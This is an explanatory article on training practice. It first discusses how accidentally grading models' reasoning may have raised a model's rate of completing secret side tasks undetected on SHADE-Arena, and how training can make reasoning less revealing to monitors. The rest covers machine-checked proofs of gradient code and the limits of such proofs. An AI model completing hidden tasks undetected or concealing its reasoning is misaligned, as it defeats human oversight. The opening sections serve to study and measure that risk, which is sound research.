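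#### Comparisons between Anthropic's models

Anthropic doesn't know whether its error significantly affected Mythos Preview's reasoning. One of its tests, SHADE-Arena, gives a model a secret side task and measures how often the model completes it undetected. In runs with long reasoning, Mythos Preview did so about 3.8% of the time, compared with about 0% for earlier models. Grading the reasoning could have caused this increase. But Opus 4.6 had trained with the same error, and Mythos Preview's much greater capability could also explain the increase.

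Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8 make a slightly better comparison, since the exposed share fell from 7.8% to 0.1%. Anthropic found that their rates of undetected success were roughly comparable. This is evidence against a large effect on this ability, but the models differ in other ways that could have hidden one. Retraining one model with the error corrected, as OpenAI did for GPT-5.4 Instant, avoids most of this problem.

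### Pressure that doesn't pass through a grader

Even if every environment satisfies the relation, training can still shape how the reasoning reads. Developers often begin training a new model on transcripts from older ones, so it may inherit their habits, including any that came from exposed reasoning. Anthropic acknowledges that it filtered some of these transcripts with tools that could read the reasoning. Rewards for the final answer can also affect the reasoning, because one network writes both. Anthropic's models sometimes reason in the answer itself, which the grader is supposed to see.

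Redwood Research considers it very plausible that inherited habits and spillover matter more than OpenAI's small amount of accidental grading. In its earlier post on Anthropic, one writer guesses that Anthropic's models reveal much less of their reasoning than OpenAI's do, largely because of indirect pressure rather than accidental grading.

Developers can also add pressure by changing the training whenever monitoring reveals a problem. Anthropic limits this by using separate data for each stage. Developers recreate the problem in a small fixed test and try corrections against it. They take the new training data from a third source and don't use the monitoring data to test or train the correction, so monitoring can still provide independent evidence of whether the correction worked.

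## A machine-checked proof of gradient code

A test runs code on only some inputs, so an audit can refute a privacy guarantee but can't establish one. A mathematical proof can cover every input. Selsam, Liang and Dill (2017), in *Developing Bug-Free Machine Learning Systems With Formal Mathematics*, describe Certigrad, a program that estimates gradients for models with random steps. They proved that its estimates are unbiased and had a computer check the proof. They present this as the first use of the technique in building a machine learning system.

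### What a proof assistant does

A proof assistant combines a programming language, a language for stating theorems and a set of tools for building proofs. Certigrad uses one called Lean. The programmer writes the code and a theorem that defines what it means for the code to be correct, then gives commands that break the theorem into smaller goals until each one follows from known rules. A small separate program checks the finished proof, so nobody has to understand the proof to trust it.

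Selsam and colleagues demonstrate this on the softplus function, log(1 + eˣ). Suppose a programmer codes its slope as 1/(1 + eˣ) and tries to prove that this is right for every x. Lean applies the rules for differentiating logarithms and exponentials, which leaves the goal

1/(1 + eˣ) = eˣ/(1 + eˣ)

This is false unless x is 0, so the proof can't succeed. The right-hand side is what the code should have returned. A unit test at x = 0 would have missed the error, because both sides are 0.5 there.

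### The theorem

Certigrad works on stochastic computation graphs. These are networks of operations, called nodes, some of which draw random numbers. The final nodes hold costs, and the loss is the average of their sum over the random draws. A procedure called bprop takes one set of draws and works backwards from the costs to estimate the gradient. For a single parameter θ, the theorem is

E[bprop(g, θ, X)] = ∇ E[cost(g, X)]

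where g is the graph, X holds the values at its nodes, and ∇ is the slope with respect to θ. In words, the estimates average out to the true gradient of the loss. The theorem holds for every graph and every θ that meet four conditions:

- Each node has a unique identifier, and each cost is a single number.
- Certain nodes, which depend on the graph's structure, are differentiable whatever the random draws turn out to be.
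- Every function that the theorem averages has a well-defined average.
- Taking the slope of each average gives the same result as averaging the slopes.

Code can give wrong gradients when these conditions fail. Suppose x is θ plus standard normal noise, and the cost is 1 if x is positive and 0 otherwise. At θ = 0, the average cost rises with θ at a rate of 0.40. But the cost is flat on both sides of the jump, so backpropagating through it gives a gradient of 0 on practically every draw. The second condition excludes this graph because the cost isn't differentiable at the jump.

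Selsam and colleagues therefore wrote another program that tries to prove the conditions for a particular model. They used it on a variational autoencoder, a network that encodes each image as a few random numbers and learns to reconstruct the image from them. The KL penalty in language model training would be a good candidate for a similar theorem, since its correct gradient is also the slope of an average over random draws.

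### What failed proofs exposed

The researchers began with a version of bprop that always returned zero and used the proof to work out what code to write. When a goal required a branch of the program to return a value with a certain average, they worked out what that value had to be and wrote the code for it. This produced a simple, slow program. They then wrote a faster one that stores intermediate results, and set out to prove that it was equivalent to the first. The new code was short, but it contained two mistakes, one conceptual and one in the syntax. Both mistakes led to goals that the researchers couldn't prove, and from those goals they could see how to correct the code.

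Failed proof attempts also exposed errors in the theorem, so a failed attempt does not always mean the code is faulty. The original statement lacked the first two conditions, which the researchers added when the proof stalled.

The last two conditions came later, because the researchers had started from simplified axioms, the mathematical facts that a proof takes for granted. This is risky, since one false axiom can make it possible to prove anything. For example, x/x = 1 looks harmless, but without the condition that x isn't 0 it gives

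0 = 0 × 1 = 0 × (0/0) = (0 × 0)/0 = 0/0 = 1

Selsam and colleagues had left out conditions about integrals to save work. Correcting the axioms changed the theorem but not the code, so work on the early, unsound proof had already removed all the errors they found.

They also proved that two common rewrites of a model leave its loss unchanged. One replaces an average with a formula that is easy to get wrong by hand. If x is normal with mean μ and variance σ², the average log density of x under a standard normal distribution is −½(σ² + μ² + log 2π). A programmer who writes −μ² instead of +μ² could discover the bias by simulation but would still have to search the algebra for the cause, whereas a proof attempt would stop at the incorrect step.

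### Speed, and what the proof leaves out

The proof adds nothing to the running time, because the computer checks it only once. Selsam and colleagues trained their autoencoder on handwritten digits with Certigrad and with TensorFlow, a standard library. The loss fell at the same rate, and Certigrad took 7% longer per pass through the data. The test used a small model on two processor cores, so it isn't evidence about large-scale training. The researchers concede that the method substantially increased their total workload, though they found the work less mentally demanding.

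Certigrad achieved this speed by using Eigen, an ordinary numerical library that the proof doesn't cover, for its matrix calculations. The proof also leaves out some other parts of the running program.

| Part of the program | What the proof assumes or omits | Example of an error that could pass |
|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | Numbers have unlimited precision | At x = 1,000, eˣ/(1 + eˣ) becomes infinity divided by infinity instead of 1 |
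| Matrix calculations | Eigen computes the functions in the proof | A routine multiplies by a matrix with its rows and columns swapped |
| Random draws | Each sampling routine matches its stated distribution | The normal generator receives a variance instead of a standard deviation |
| Random generator's state | Successive draws are independent | The program reuses an old state, so two nodes get the same number |
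| Weight update | The theorem covers only the gradient | The program adds the gradient instead of subtracting it |

The first row concerns the corrected softplus slope, so even a formula with a complete proof can fail on a real computer. Selsam and colleagues reply that rounding errors are well understood, that further proofs could rule them out, and that they are a different kind of problem from the mathematical mistakes Certigrad was meant to prevent. But rounding can matter a great deal in practice, as in the training run at Amazon where it erased most updates to the 16-bit weights.

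The tests for samplers and other components can cover several of these gaps cheaply, including the mistaken variance in the third row.

### Which parts of training recent proofs reach

*TorchLean* (George, Cruden and colleagues, 2026) extends the approach to modern networks. It proves that backpropagation gives the exact derivative for any graph in its system whose individual operations have correct derivatives. The theorem treats the graph as an ordinary function, so unlike Certigrad's theorem, it doesn't involve an average over random draws. TorchLean also makes each array's dimensions part of its type, which prevents a program from combining arrays of incompatible shapes.

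TorchLean narrows the arithmetic gap with a bit-by-bit model of 32-bit numbers. George and colleagues prove that its basic operations round correctly, except when a result overflows or is undefined. Using this model is slow. In one experiment, a small search for weaknesses in a neural controller took 0.015 seconds in PyTorch and about 1,212 seconds in TorchLean, roughly 80,000 times as long. TorchLean can run faster on graphics processors, but it then relies on tests or assumptions about the graphics processor code. It includes optimisers such as Adam and can train agents with PPO, but running an algorithm inside a proof assistant doesn't prove that the whole training loop is correct.

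Proofs about derivatives have become easier to write because Lean now has Mathlib, a large library of proved mathematics. Selsam and colleagues had to build their own library and assume many of the basic rules. *Automatic Certified Differentiation in Lean* (Shahin, 2026) presents a program that uses Mathlib to find derivatives and prove them correct. For log(3/x), it returns the derivative −1/x, the condition that x isn't 0, and a proof. The program handled all 500 randomly generated test functions, with a median time of 0.18 seconds, but it accepts only functions of one variable, and a network's loss can depend on billions.

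Other work formalises the theory of optimisers. *ProofLoom* (2026) uses AI agents to turn published convergence proofs for stochastic optimisation into Lean proofs, and *A Domain-Specific Harness for End-to-End Automation of Optimization Research* (2026) includes a 7,384-line Lean development for an accelerated gradient method. Such proofs are about a mathematical model of the algorithm. *ProofLoom* notes that one published algorithm can have several Lean models, so someone still has to show that the training code matches the chosen model.

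*A Verified Implementation of the L\*-Algorithm in Lean* (2026) avoids this gap by proving properties of code that runs. L\* asks a teacher questions to learn a simple machine that recognises patterns in strings. The proof guarantees that learning finishes if such a machine exists and the teacher's counterexamples are genuine. It covers a complete learning algorithm, but L\* does not train a neural network by gradient descent.

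The largest recent project concerns ordinary software. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (October 2026) reported that Claude had proved security properties of the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries, in a collaboration with the verification company Theorem. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026), the proofs cover 239 small test programs built from these libraries. They guarantee that, within a model of a RISC-V processor and the Linux operating system, each program exits normally on any input under 64 MB, without a crash, a memory error or a failed assertion.

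According to OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026), the proofs contain about 180 million lines, including around 600,000 for a program of 18,000 machine instructions. Writing them uncovered hundreds of bugs that random testing had missed. A training pipeline might use libraries like these to read or decompress its data. But code with most of the silent errors in earlier sections would still satisfy this kind of guarantee.

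These projects still show a large drop in the human labour needed to write proofs, which was once the main objection to them. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* (2026) reports that Claude wrote 13 million lines of Lean in 11 days, largely on its own. A theorem like Certigrad's is far smaller.

### A correct proof of the wrong property

The case for proof is strongest where errors are rare or small, because a sampling test can miss a bias smaller than its noise or one that appears only at untested settings. Certigrad's theorem rules out any bias for every graph that meets its conditions, and a finished proof can't fail on an unlucky draw. Kleppmann (2025), in *Prediction*, writes that proofs suit language models because the checker rejects any invalid argument a model invents.

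However, the checker doesn't establish whether the theorem is the one people need. Vempaty, Sompalle and colleagues (2026), in *Verified but Vacuous*, describe a program meant to return the largest number in a list. Its specification requires only that the result be at least 0. A program that always returns 0 satisfies this, so a verifier will accept the proof, but the program gives the wrong answer for the list 5, 3, 7. Requiring the result to be at least as large as every number in the list isn't enough either, since a program could return 1,000. The specification must also require the result to be in the list.

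In the same study, a language model wrote programs in Dafny, a language with a built-in verifier. The verifier accepted 99.1% of them on one benchmark, but 94.7% of the accepted programs stated no property of their result, so the verifier had checked only basics such as whether they finish. The prompt's example stated no such property either, so this reflects the set-up more than the model's ability. But 11% to 15% of verified programs failed hidden tests even in the researchers' own system, which requires each program to refer to a specification. Similarly, in mathematics, Novaknown's *Machines Verify Claude's Riemann Hypothesis Proof That No Human Has Read* (2026) reports that about 38 of 290 machine-checked files from OpenAI did not state the theorem that the accompanying paper claimed.

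Unbiasedness can also be the wrong property to prove, because it doesn't limit variance. Suppose x is normal with mean θ and variance 1, the cost is x², and θ is 1. The basic estimator from reinforcement learning is x²(x − θ). Another estimator, 2x, comes from writing x as θ plus noise and differentiating. Both average 2, the true gradient, but their variances are 30 and 4, so the first needs 7.5 times as many draws for the same precision. A program that also added 1,000 or −1,000 to each gradient on the toss of a fair coin would still satisfy the theorem but would be useless for training.

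The theorem also takes the loss as given. If a programmer flips the sign of a reward, as happened at OpenAI, Certigrad's guarantee still holds, and the program returns unbiased gradients that train the model to do worse. The guarantee would also hold for the faulty averaging in gradient accumulation if the programmer had written that average into the graph.

Tolmach and Klaus (2026), in *The proof is in the spec*, argue that as proofs become easier to produce, the main difficulty becomes writing the specifications and models. This is hard for training code because much of it has no agreed specification. To verify a PPO implementation, someone would first have to choose whether to use the paper or OpenAI's code as the specification. Wayne (2026), in *What TLA+ can and can't check*, notes more generally that verification requires a property to verify. The goal that a model should write good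 summaries is too imprecise to be stated as a theorem.

Some requirements in training are easier to state, such as the rule that a grader must not see a model's reasoning. A proof would only have to show that the code assembling the grader's input produces the same text whatever the reasoning contains. It wouldn't have to describe how the grader judges an answer. If the code also passed on a summary of the reasoning, the proof would fail.
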